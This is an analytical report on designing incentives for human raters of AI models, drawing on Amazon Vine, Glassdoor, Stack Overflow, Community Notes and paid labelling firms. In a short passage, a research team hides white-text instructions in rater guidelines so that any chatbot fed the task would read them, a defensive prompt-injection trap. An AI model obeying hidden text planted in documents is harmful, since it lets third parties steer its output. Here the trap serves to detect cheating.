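Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was shutting down, according to Nico's *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter about failed startups. It had raised $33 million, signed up more than 1.3 million people and found several AI laboratories willing to pay for its data. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said the future is "not just models but agentic systems" (models that use tools and carry out tasks), according to a news report reproduced by Infinity Compliance. He thought this made it hard for a company selling crowdsourced model comparisons to survive.

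Nico adds two possible reasons. Laboratories were spending more on expert labels, and users may have tired of reading several answers when they wanted one that worked. The second would be a problem for any scheme where people rate as they chat, but Nico offers little evidence for it beyond Yupp's decision to add a feature that helped people choose.

This evidence doesn't show whether access makes people rate honestly. Yupp offered access and cash together, so nobody can separate their effects, and it didn't publish how many of its votes were careless. The number of sign-ups also doesn't show how many people kept rating. Nico reports that Yupp collected millions of preferences a month, but even five million a month would average only about four per person signed up.

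By that June, Arena was selling evaluations based on unpaid votes at a rate of $100 million a year, so Yupp's closure doesn't show that nobody would buy comparisons. Yupp had to pay its raters, while Arena, its main rival, didn't. But this isn't a fair test of paying raters against not paying them, because Arena was already well known when Yupp opened.

The French government's comparison site, *compar:IA* (2026), offers an even smaller reward. After visitors give feedback, it reveals which models wrote the answers and estimates the environmental impact of producing them. Visitors could vote at random to see the names, but they have no reason to do so many times. This reward therefore attracts less abuse than credits do, although visitors also lose interest in it sooner.

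### Amazon's two tiers of reviewers

The nearest thing to Madsen and Shmaya's two tiers is probably Amazon Vine, which gives free products to people who review them. Amazon invites reviewers based on how insightful their past reviews were, and sellers can enter products that have fewer than 30 reviews. Members belong to a Silver or a Gold tier. A member's blog post, *Criteria for staying in vine and for being Gold tier* (2025), gives the main rules:

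| | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Products a member may order each day | 3 | 8 |
| Value of each product | Usually up to $100 | No limit |
| Orders required in six months | None | 80 |
| Share of orders to review | 90% | 90% |
| Insightfulness score required | None listed | Excellent |

The post's author advises against Gold and thinks Silver is the better deal for someone who orders only things they want.

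Amazon requires Gold members to order 80 products in six months, or about three a week, whereas the designer in the theory only limits use. A member who wants only 50 products orders the other 30 just to stay in Gold. The author complains that people fill the quota with cheap items they don't want and then write poor reviews of them. Amazon has a reason to push for volume because it charges a seller only after the first review appears.

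An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If people had to rate answers to 80 of their own questions, those with only 50 questions would invent 30 more. The extra ratings would be for prompts nobody cared about, and the raters would have little reason to read the answers. Asking people to judge pairs the developer chose avoids this, although the work is duller.

Amazon has changed Vine's rules over time. In Pocketables' *Vine isn't quite what I expected* (2022), another member puts the Gold quota at 100 reviews and complains of pages of useless ones, even though other customers' "helpful" votes affected who stayed in the programme. According to Command Linux, Amazon introduced the insightfulness score in June 2025 for members whose evaluation periods began that September or later. Shulex's *Understanding Amazon's Review Insightfulness Score* (2026) describes the score as a measure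 of a review's value and depth. So both Amazon and Midjourney found that counting contributions was not enough.

People can write long, detailed reviews of products they barely used, so a review's depth doesn't show that it is honest. Amazon requires Vine reviews to be "independent and unbiased", and members get the product whether they praise it or not. This removes the most obvious reason to lie but doesn't reward telling the truth, and the same is true of access tiers.

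Reviewers can also keep the trust that came with their status after their work gets worse. The University at Buffalo (2024) describes a study of nearly 9,000 people who lost "elite" status on Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses. The researchers used data from 2006 to 2018 to compare them with similar reviewers before and after the loss. Yelp still displays the years in which someone was elite, and Kar, a marketing professor at the university, says that readers go on trusting these reviewers more than their current reviews deserve. A developer that gives extra weight to labels from its top tier could make the same error, so it should base the weight on recent checks of each rater's work rather than on tier.

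### One review for full access

Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, provides better evidence of how an access requirement affects ratings. Under its "give-to-get" rule, in place since 2007, a new visitor can look at three items, such as salaries or reviews, and must then contribute something to get full access, which is the only tier.

Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, argue that the rule makes reviews more representative, because people with moderate opinions seldom write reviews without an incentive. Using 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016, they compared voluntary reviews with those people wrote when they reached the barrier. After adjusting for differences such as age, education and industry, voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more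 likely to give five.

These differences are small, but they changed some rankings. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing among people who had reached the barrier, but below that industry among volunteers. The true effect may be larger, because Marinescu and colleagues had to count someone as a volunteer if they reached the barrier, left and came back later to write a review.

*Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017), an earlier analysis of about 116,000 reviews, found the same pattern but with different figures. The rule reduced one-star reviews by 3.6 points and five-star reviews by 2.1. On those figures, reviews given in exchange for access averaged about 0.06 stars higher than voluntary ones, whereas in the later study they averaged about 0.04 stars lower. The evidence that the rule reduces extreme ratings is therefore fairly good, but its effect on the average is unclear. Chamberlain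 worked for Glassdoor, which had an interest in showing that its rule helped.

Fewer extreme ratings don't necessarily mean more honest ones. Someone who only wants to get past the barrier might click three stars without thinking, which would also make the ratings look more moderate. If a quarter of voluntary reviews gave five stars, about one person in six doing this would be enough to lower the five-star share by 4.3 points.

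The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 639 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person got 20 cents for taking part. Some had to rate their main employer to get the money, while others were paid even if they declined. The researchers treated the compulsory ratings as the closest thing to the truth, because nobody dropped out. People who chose to rate without any extra incentive gave just over half a star less than those who had to rate, according to Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?*.

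Different incentives had different effects on how many people agreed to rate:

| Incentive | Share who agreed to rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Extra 15 cents | 83.9% |
| A reminder that ratings help other people | 81.5% |

An extra 5 cents didn't noticeably change participation. But with any of the incentives, including the 5 cents, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between voluntary and compulsory ratings. They planned for only about 50 people per group, so a moderate bias could easily have remained. The experiment also tested money and appeals to goodwill, not access, and it didn't measure how many Glassdoor visitors click through the barrier carelessly.

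The reminder also made ratings more negative among people who had to rate anyway, perhaps because they didn't want to mislead others into taking a bad job. But it brought in more people with positive views, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Rewards can also change what people write. In the American Marketing Association's *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews* (2022), a researcher describes investigating whether incentives make reviews more positive, after earlier work found that incentives can make an activity more enjoyable.

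Comparisons largely avoid this problem. If a reward puts raters in a good mood and they would rate both answers half a star higher, the gap between the answers stays the same. A good mood can still inflate thumbs-up ratings, so a developer that rewards feedback should prefer comparisons.

### Would requiring ratings change which answer wins?

People with strong opinions are still more likely to vote, so comparisons are open to the same bias that Glassdoor's rule addresses. Suppose 55 of 100 users slightly prefer answer A and 45 strongly prefer B. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second group vote, A gets 2.75 votes on average and B gets 9. The reward model learns to predict that B wins 77% of the time, although most users prefer A.

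If everyone had to rate the pair in return for access, A would win 55% of the time. If a fifth of them clicked at random, A would still win 54% of the time. A rating requirement that brings in ordinary users can therefore correct the ranking of two answers despite some random labels.

It is less certain that A is better for the group. If a strong preference matters five times as much as a slight one, the group would benefit more from B. Voluntary voting picked B because people who care more are more likely to vote, so the result partly reflected how strongly people felt, which a single label doesn't record. For the same reason, low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant might do better under voluntary voting, if they notice when an answer leaves it out.

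A developer that requires ratings must also decide how to handle people with no preference. Glassdoor's reviewers can give three stars, and Midjourney's raters can skip a pair. People will guess if skipped pairs don't count towards the requirement, but if they do count, someone can earn access by skipping everything. A sensible compromise is to count a limited number of skips and include some pairs with an obvious winner to catch people who skip without looking.

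## Do tiers keep volunteers rating?

In the three-type example, casual users leave because access is worth less to them than the effort of rating, and the designer plans for this. But when a keen user leaves after six months because the work has become dull, the developer loses labels it was counting on and has to find someone else to provide them.

In Madsen and Shmaya's model, members leave after a random length of time, not because the scheme has worn them out, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them. Each member's gain from access and the burden of contributing never change, and members judge the scheme by their total gain over the whole time they belong to it.

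The best two-tier scheme leaves no margin for rating to become more tiresome. Keen users gain 0.8 from either tier and moderate users gain nothing from theirs, so if rating became even slightly more burdensome for everyone, keen users would move to the partial tier and moderate users would leave the scheme. Average contributions would fall from 0.3 to less than 0.07. The developer could guard against this by setting the tiers as if rating were 10% more burdensome for everyone than it is. Uptime would then be 0.287 instead of 0.30, and average welfare would be about 8% lower, but the scheme would still work if rating became modestly more tiresome.

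### Ranks, awards and upvotes

People seem to work hard for a rank until they get it. In *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, Goes, Guo and Lin (2016) studied a large question-and-answer site where users earn points and rise through ranks. Users contributed more before reaching a rank and significantly less afterwards, although the effects were smaller at higher ranks.

*Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, which covers 994 users, shows that effort began to fall slightly before users officially had enough points for the first rank. They were probably already counting points for answers that askers had not yet accepted. A rater who has submitted enough labels for a tier could similarly ease off while the developer is still checking those labels.

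An award that nobody is working towards avoids this problem. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested one on the German-language Wikipedia. Each month for eleven months from September 2012, Gallus screened out vandals, picked 150 of the remaining newcomers at random, and put a small graphic award on their pages. Among the 4,007 editors in the experiment, 42% of the winners were active the following month, compared with 35% of the others. Winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters, even though the award came with no money and went to pseudonymous accounts.

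A developer can't easily keep volunteers from knowing they missed a tier, because it publishes the requirements. Gallus randomised only the lowest level of the award, since people who tried for the next level and missed it might have been discouraged.

Even an anonymous upvote has some effect. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, ran an experiment in 2022 on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They gave no upvotes, one or two to new questions from 22,856 users, and then watched what those users did next:

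| | No added upvote | One or two upvotes | Relative increase after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% | 1.1%, not significant |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 6.4% |

A second upvote made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Feeling appreciated explains only part of the effect on answering. Upvoted questions also rank higher on the site and so attract more answers, which could explain up to about two-thirds of the effect. The researchers lost about a third of their intended sample, mainly because users deleted their questions, and they lost more from the group without upvotes. Under the worst assumptions about the missing users, the four-week effects on asking and answering could each be zero.

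The ranks and the Wikipedia award gave only recognition. A Stack Overflow upvote also gives the user 10 reputation points, which count toward access to privileges such as voting and editing. The median user in the experiment started with 15 points, so one upvote raised that total by two-thirds.

### Does access work better than recognition?

*Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 12,182 people who answered questions on Stack Overflow. An anonymous upvote made them about 15% more likely to answer again. To separate the effects of privileges and social motives, Jiang used the results to simulate removing each one. In the simulation, the share of people willing to contribute fell to 84% of its usual level without privileges and to 26% without social motives.

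The second figure overstates the importance of recognition, because Jiang's category of social motives also includes altruism and the pleasure of helping. The first figure probably understates how well access could motivate an AI developer's raters. Stack Overflow's privileges mostly let people help run the site, and anyone can read the answers for free. Most people would surely value more use of a good model above the right to edit other people's posts.

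Recognition is also harder to give for labels, because other users never see them. The developer would have to thank the raters itself, and an automated message may mean less than a vote from another programmer. Wachs and colleagues note that their experiment took place before ChatGPT, when users could safely assume that upvotes came from people.

Access can keep people working after they earn it if it improves the work itself. In *Delegation as Incentive for Public Good Provision*, Bregolin (2025) studied 2,625 users of a question site for people learning English, run by Stack Overflow's parent company. Users below a points threshold can only suggest edits to other people's posts, and someone has to approve them. Above the threshold, their edits take effect at once. People edited more after crossing it, whereas the users in the study of ranks did less after reaching their ranks.

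In February 2016 the site raised the threshold from 1,000 points to 2,000, including for people who had already qualified. The 94 users with scores between the two could still suggest edits, but they stopped almost immediately. Editing among them later recovered, mainly because some had reached 2,000 points. Only a handful of the 94 were editing in any given week, so this is weak evidence. It also can't show whether they stopped because they felt cheated or because they disliked waiting for approval.

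Access to a chatbot doesn't make rating more pleasant, so permanent access would probably work more like a rank than the editing right. A developer could add a reward that does, such as fewer attention checks for people with a good record.

Bregolin's model also suggests that a points threshold favours people who are less likely to stay. It divides users into a committed 19%, who keep contributing for longer, and a larger group of enthusiasts, who do more at first but are more likely to stop. The enthusiasts reach the threshold sooner and so spend more of their active time with the editing right. In the simulations, the site got the most contributions, and the best ones, when everyone had the right from the start. A rating scheme can't give everyone access to the AI model from the start, since people would then have little reason to rate.

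### Earning the right to write on Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who normally disagree find it helpful. New contributors can rate notes but not write them. Under rules that Twitter announced in 2022, they start with a Rating Impact score of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. Contributors who repeatedly write unhelpful notes can temporarily lose the right to write more.

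Social Media Today explains that contributors raise the score by helping to identify notes as helpful or unhelpful before the outcome is known. This is a form of agreement check, so it gives people a reason to predict the consensus instead of saying what they think. But the consensus has to include people with different political views, which makes it harder to earn the right by siding with one political group.

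The rule at first applied only to newcomers. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that Twitter then extended it to everyone, saying the rule had greatly improved the quality of notes. Existing contributors kept the right if they had already scored five for rating or at least one for writing. This was gentler than the change on the English-learning site, because either kind of past work could qualify them.

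Community Notes has kept growing, but its writers don't stay as long as they used to. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025; revised with data to June 2026) reports that 1.41 million people have ever written or rated a note, up from 930,000 at the end of 2024. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later. The share fell to 34% for people who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half.

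These losses were hard to see in 2023 and 2024 because X was opening the programme to new countries, and more writers joined than left. The programme now covers the whole world and can't expand that way again. A developer would therefore have to work to get the steady supply of replacements described in the theory.

It is unclear whether having a note published encourages people to write more. Only about 10% of notes are published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new writers whose first note scored just above the threshold for publication with those whose first note scored just below it. In 2025, Indicator reported that, in an early version of the study, publication made people 5% more likely to write again. In the revised version, the researchers conclude that any benefit is unclear.

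All these figures describe writers, who have already earned their reward. Nobody has published similar figures for how long people keep rating. About 605,000 people rate or write in a month, but only about 40,000 of them write, so roughly 14 in 15 only rate. Some of them are presumably trying to earn the right to write. But Indicator reported that by late 2025 only about 280,000 of the programme's nearly 1.3 million members had ever written a note, so most raters seem to have some other reason to take part.

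### How the ratings guide AI writers

AI programs have also written notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest, called the Community Writer, which their own team built. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that people found helpful enough to publish, while using 22% of all ratings. Volunteers' judgements guide it throughout:

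1. A model trained on which posts received helpful notes in the past chooses posts to work on.
2. Two versions of X's language model, Grok, draft notes. The company trained one of them further on Community Notes data.
3. A model trained on past ratings picks each version's best draft, and several filters reject weak ones.
4. After the program submits a note, another model follows the incoming ratings and deletes the note if it is unlikely to succeed.

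The model in the third step works much like a reward model, since it uses ratings of old notes to score new ones that nobody has rated. Volunteers who joined to check facts are therefore also helping to train and supervise an AI.

AI programs may make the volunteers' reward, permission to write notes, less valuable. The programs can write notes but not rate them, so people have more to rate and less need to write. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% have notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to offer an alternative, but some may have stopped bothering to write. The AI writers can't fully explain the decline in retention, though, because it began before they arrived.

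X makes AI writers keep earning their access. The number of notes an AI writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate over the past 14 days. The hit rate is helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. To see the largest selection of posts, an AI writer also needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days.

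Human writers would do badly under X's rules for AI writers. On comparable notes, 10.4% of theirs are helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, and the difference gives them a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer needs 5% to see more than the smallest selection of posts. X can set such strict rules because they don't discourage software, although they might discourage the people who run it. Of the 32 AI accounts that earned the right to publish and used it, 19 were still active.

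### What changes when rating goes on for months?

Long-term raters can learn the answers to the checks. Suppose a developer draws ten golden questions a week from a pool of 100, and raters share the answers online. After ten weeks, a typical rater has seen about 65 of them. Someone who remembers those answers and guesses the rest would pass the earlier ten-question test 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a careful rater who knows none of the answers in advance. The developer therefore has to keep replacing the questions, which adds to the scheme's cost.

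Repeated tests also fail some careful raters by chance. If people have to pass the ten-question test every month to keep their tier, only about one careful rater in five will keep it for a year. With thirty questions, a careful rater passes each test 97.4% of the time, and nearly three-quarters keep their tier for the year. Losing access after honest work could easily seem unfair, and the developer might lose some of its best raters.

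A better rule would take the tier away only after two failures in a row. Even with ten questions, about 86% of careful raters would then keep it all year, while 69% of people clicking at random would lose it within two months.

People's needs also vary from month to month. Suppose full-time use is worth 10 to someone in busy months and nothing in quiet ones. They gain 2.3 from the full tier in a busy month and lose 0.7 in a quiet one. The theory treats them as an ordinary keen user who gains 0.8, because the average value of full-time use to them is 5. If they can join and leave each month, they will rate only in the busy months, and the developer will get half the labels. A tier that covered a busy month and a quiet one would keep them rating in both, if they had to do the work before getting access.

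### Should earned access expire?

Raters who earn permanent access have no further reason to rate. If access expires, they have to keep rating to renew it, but they may also decide to leave at each renewal.

Suppose one developer gives permanent access for 1,200 labels in the first month, and another gives a month's access for every 100 labels. As before, labels lose a tenth of their value each month. The table shows how many fresh labels the pool is worth for each rater the developer originally recruited:

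| Month | Permanent access | Monthly access, nobody leaves | Monthly access, 10% leave each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 709 | 469 | 354 |
| 12 | 377 | 718 | 377 |
| 24 | 106 | 920 | 213 |

If nobody leaves, monthly access produces a better pool than permanent access from the ninth month. If 10% of raters leave each month, it catches up only after a year. At that rate, 28% of the original raters would remain after twelve months, close to the 31% of recent Community Notes writers who were still active a year later. Permanent access may therefore suit a developer that needs many labels for one release, and monthly access may suit one that has to keep a model up to date.

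The comparison favors permanent access because it assumes that people would give 1,200 labels, or 19 hours of work at 57 seconds each, before getting anything back. They would also have to trust the developer not to change the terms afterwards, as the English-learning site did. If permanent access is worth twice the effort of earning it, the work isn't worthwhile for raters who think they will probably lose access as soon as they earn it.

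With monthly access, a rater risks at most about an hour and a half of work if the developer changes the terms. Monthly access also protects the developer from raters who stop rating.

But monthly renewal also lets the developer raise the requirement often. Someone who chooses the full tier shows that they value access highly, and may worry that the developer will respond by asking for more. In the three-type example, keen users gain equally from both tiers, so even a slight worry would make them choose the partial one. A developer could reassure them by fixing the requirements for a year while still letting access expire each month.

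## Where does paid labour break the model?

A developer that can't keep its volunteers can pay other people to rate its models. Madsen and Shmaya rule this out by assuming the designer can't offer money. They point out that earlier work on recommender systems assumes the same, and that most platforms don't pay users to try new products. Neither point justifies the assumption for AI developers, which already buy labels in large numbers.

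A hired rater may have no use for the model. For example, a retired nurse who judges medical answers for $60 an hour may never use a chatbot herself, so no access tier would attract her. In the theory, her benefit-cost ratio is zero and she doesn't volunteer, but a wage gives her a reason to rate answers anyway.

Wages can also directly compensate raters for work they find very burdensome. Suppose a mathematician minds an hour of checking proofs as much as losing $100, and full access is worth $20 a month to her. However the developer designs its tiers, she will work at most 12 minutes a month for access, but she would work a whole day for $110 an hour.

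Finally, a developer that can buy labels doesn't have to shut users out to get them. Restricting access was worthwhile only because it stopped keen users from posing as casual ones to avoid rating work, and users have no such work to avoid if the developer buys its labels.

### How low does the wage have to be?

Suppose the developer in the three-type example hires outside raters at a wage of w per unit of feedback, where one unit is what a user would give by contributing all the time. Count money in the same units as benefits, and assume the hired raters make every repair at once, so that the machine always works. Upkeep then takes one unit per user, and average welfare is

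2.03 − w,

the average benefit of full-time use minus the wage bill. The first-best volunteer scheme, which nobody could leave, gave 0.517. Paying for all the feedback and giving everyone full access beats it if w is below 1.52. The two-tier scheme gave 0.267, so paying beats that one if w is below 1.77. Since contributing costs a user 1 per unit, hired raters can cost half as much again as the users' own effort and still be the better choice.

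The figure of 1.52 is also the threshold y from the first-best scheme. The two match because y, in Madsen and Shmaya's interpretation, is the most the designer would pay to have a broken machine fixed immediately.

At higher wages, hiring some raters alongside the volunteers can still be worthwhile. Suppose the developer adds 0.01 units of hired feedback per user to the two-tier scheme. Uptime rises by 0.012, more than the amount bought, because moderate users get more access and rate more in return. Each keen user gains 0.072 and other users gain nothing, so average welfare rises by 0.024 before wages. Hiring is therefore worthwhile at any wage up to 2.4.

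The best arrangement at each wage follows from the same constraints:

| Wage per unit | Best arrangement | Hired feedback per user | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.52 | Everyone gets full access and nobody has to rate | 1 | 1 |
| 1.52 to 1.67 | Everyone gets full access and contributes 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.67 to 2.40 | Keen and moderate users get full access and contribute 0.50 each, and casual users leave | 0.17 | 0.50 |
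| Above 2.40 | The two-tier volunteer scheme | 0 | 0.30 |

Two tiers appear only in the last row. Even a modest amount of paid labour makes the AI model good enough that moderate users will accept the same terms as keen users, so the partial tier disappears.

Paying does better partly because hired raters work faster than users. If they worked no faster, uptime would stay at 0.5, and paying for everything would beat the first-best scheme only at wages below 1 and the two-tier scheme only at wages below 1.5.

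So far the wage bill has counted as a cost to the group as a whole, but it also matters who funds it. If the users split a wage of 1.5 equally, moderate users would leave, because they would be paying 1.5 for something worth 1 to them. The developer could sell subscriptions instead, but it would again have to make them attractive to each type. At a wage of 1.47, it could charge keen users 4.2 for full access and moderate users 0.2 for a fifth of full access. That would exactly cover the wages and leave everyone as well off as in the two-tier volunteer scheme. If users have to fund the wages themselves, paying raters therefore makes them better off only if w is below 1.47, instead of 1.77.

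### Who pays the experts?

For now, the developers are paying. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to company financial documents that The Information reported on in July. About 91% of this came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. These companies have to recover the money from their customers or spend their investors' money.

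The market has grown very fast. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known labelling company (Palazzolo and Weinberg, *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*). Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, up from $1 billion the year before (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). In November its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The Next Web reports that the annualised revenue of Handshake, a competitor, rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion in April.

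These figures are much larger than the $100 million a year that Arena earns from unpaid votes, but they include the experts' pay. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter. At that margin, Mercor keeps $660 million of $2 billion in annual revenue. Its revenue is therefore twenty times Arena's, but it keeps only about seven times as much, before either company's other costs.

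Developers are also buying a different kind of judgement. A computer can check whether code runs, which is one reason models became good at programming, but it can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way. Developers therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers this shift. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitations of office software where AI agents can practise. According to Lazarus, Mercor's experts write the tasks and rubrics for such environments.

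A developer can use a rubric to grade every later attempt at the same task, whereas a label covers only one pair of answers. An expert's hour is therefore worth more when spent on rubrics. Rubrics are also harder to get from volunteers, because one task can take several hours and has nothing to do with their own use of the model.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's analysis of 3,988 open roles in early December 2026, found work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. If a label took 419 seconds, as the difficult comparisons described earlier did, it would cost $35 at $300 an hour and $2.80 at $24.

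For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In the three-type example, a wage 1.6 times higher is enough to move the developer from paying for everything to paying for nothing. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about volunteers depending on which platform it asked for a quote.

### Do hired raters do the work themselves?

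Money gives people a reason to let a chatbot do the rating, just as valuable access does. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. But summarising is an unusually tempting task to hand to a model, so the share may be lower for rating.

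Later estimates of AI use depend heavily on the recruitment site. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two sites in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk, either because they admitted using AI or because their copying and pasting strongly suggested it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person.

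Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, the researchers flagged none of them, though a fall from four people to none could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting. AI use seemed to fall, though it was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants avoided the work in another way, by giving useless answers such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

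Much better evidence about ordinary paid tasks comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to records of 712,930 tasks those workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers used ChatGPT for only 1% of the tasks, and the share didn't rise over time. Although 68% of the workers used it at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the tasks done with ChatGPT. On those figures, even these 21 used it for only about one task in 18.

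The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower among Prolific's workers in general, since everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly. Either way, most hired raters on a well-run site probably answer most questions themselves, which is more than the earlier studies would suggest.

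In 55% of the cases, ChatGPT supplied an answer that should have been personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, which is a concern for anyone buying preference labels. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted tasks for payment, about the same as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 reviewed tasks in which the instructions clearly banned AI. Better-paid tasks had more AI use, so higher pay isn't an obvious remedy, although those tasks may have been harder.

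People paid to rate AI answers can also use a chatbot to do the work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that one of the people hired to compare pairs of AI-written research plans was caught using a language model during a pilot. The team then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, so that a chatbot would read them if someone pasted in the whole task.

A newer worry, raised in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), is that workers will hand an entire job to an AI agent that can operate a browser. This seems rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite research finding that such agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. When Xu and Malkin tried several agents on their own survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to continue. A developer can't rely on these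 refusals, because workers who want to cheat will look for an agent that does the job.

Liu and colleagues point out that pay doesn't guarantee careful labels, so a developer still needs golden questions for hired raters. Xu and Malkin's results suggest that such checks may work. Only 67% of the people they flagged for pasting in an AI's prose passed a simple reading question that current chatbots answer correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Apparently many of the flagged people didn't use the AI for the multiple-choice questions.

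### What is the work like?

An employer can control raters in ways that a volunteer scheme can't, and some of these controls burden the workers. 凤凰网's article follows a woman it calls Katya, who lost her work in content marketing to AI and then applied to Mercor. An AI interviewed her, and to get the job she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, and nobody told her whose model they were training.

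Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. After two days the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. She soon got another offer and accepted it because she had just lost one job. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she kept rating conversations until she had to sleep.

Katya's story is only one case, but it shows how turnover differs when raters are paid. Volunteers leave when rating becomes dull or the access is no longer worth it, whereas Katya would have stayed if the client hadn't ended the project. The client presumably saved money by not keeping people it didn't need, but it will have to train new raters if it restarts the project. Workers who expect a project to end this way also have good reason to rush while the work lasts, which makes their labels less reliable.

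*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks, sudden loss of access to work and unclear standards of evaluation. Unpaid time can make an advertised rate misleading. Someone who is paid $45 an hour but spends an unpaid half hour waiting or training for every paid hour earns $30 an hour overall.

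Few of these workers seem to make a full living from this work. Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $410 million. If that went to around 30,000 professionals working each week, the number 凤凰网 reports, they averaged about $525 a week, or about 12 hours at $45 an hour. The figure is rough because the number of workers may have changed during the year and a few people probably earned much more. It fits Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which mentions laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates and full-time workers with a side job.

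Hired raters also give up some privacy that volunteers can keep, because an employer has to know who they are. In March 2026, hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. Lazarus reports that this included contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics. A volunteer scheme that asks only for an email address collects none of this data, but it has less protection against fake accounts.

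### Would paying some people put off the rest?

If a developer keeps its volunteers and also hires specialists, some volunteers may stop once they learn that others are paid for similar work. Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when payment weakens people's other reasons for doing something.

The best-known evidence is *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by Gneezy and Rustichini. In one experiment, students in Israel took a 50-question test. Those who were paid nothing per answer averaged about 28 correct answers, those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer averaged 23, and those who earned one or three shekels averaged about 34. In another experiment, pairs of teenagers collected donations for charity. They raised about 239 shekels with no reward, 154 if they could earn 1% of the total, and 219 if they could earn 10%.

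Token payments are therefore the main danger, and for charitable work even the larger payment worked no better than none. A developer that offered its volunteers half a cent a label might get fewer labels than one that only thanked them. But small payments don't always backfire. In the earlier Mechanical Turk experiment on rating employers, an extra 5 cents did no noticeable harm.

Fradkin and Holtz (2023), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied a larger payment in a randomised experiment at Airbnb. Guests who had stayed in a listing with no reviews, and had not reviewed it themselves, were offered a $25 coupon to do so. The offer drew reviews from guests who would otherwise not have written one, and these reviews were more negative on average. But they didn't increase the number of nights people booked, and were of little use to the market as a whole.

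Neither study shows what would happen to raters. Airbnb made its offer only to people who hadn't yet reviewed, so the experiment can't show whether willing reviewers would lose interest. Gneezy and Rustichini paid everyone within a group the same, whereas volunteers working alongside paid raters would see other people earning money. Both studies measured behaviour on a single occasion rather than over months of rating.

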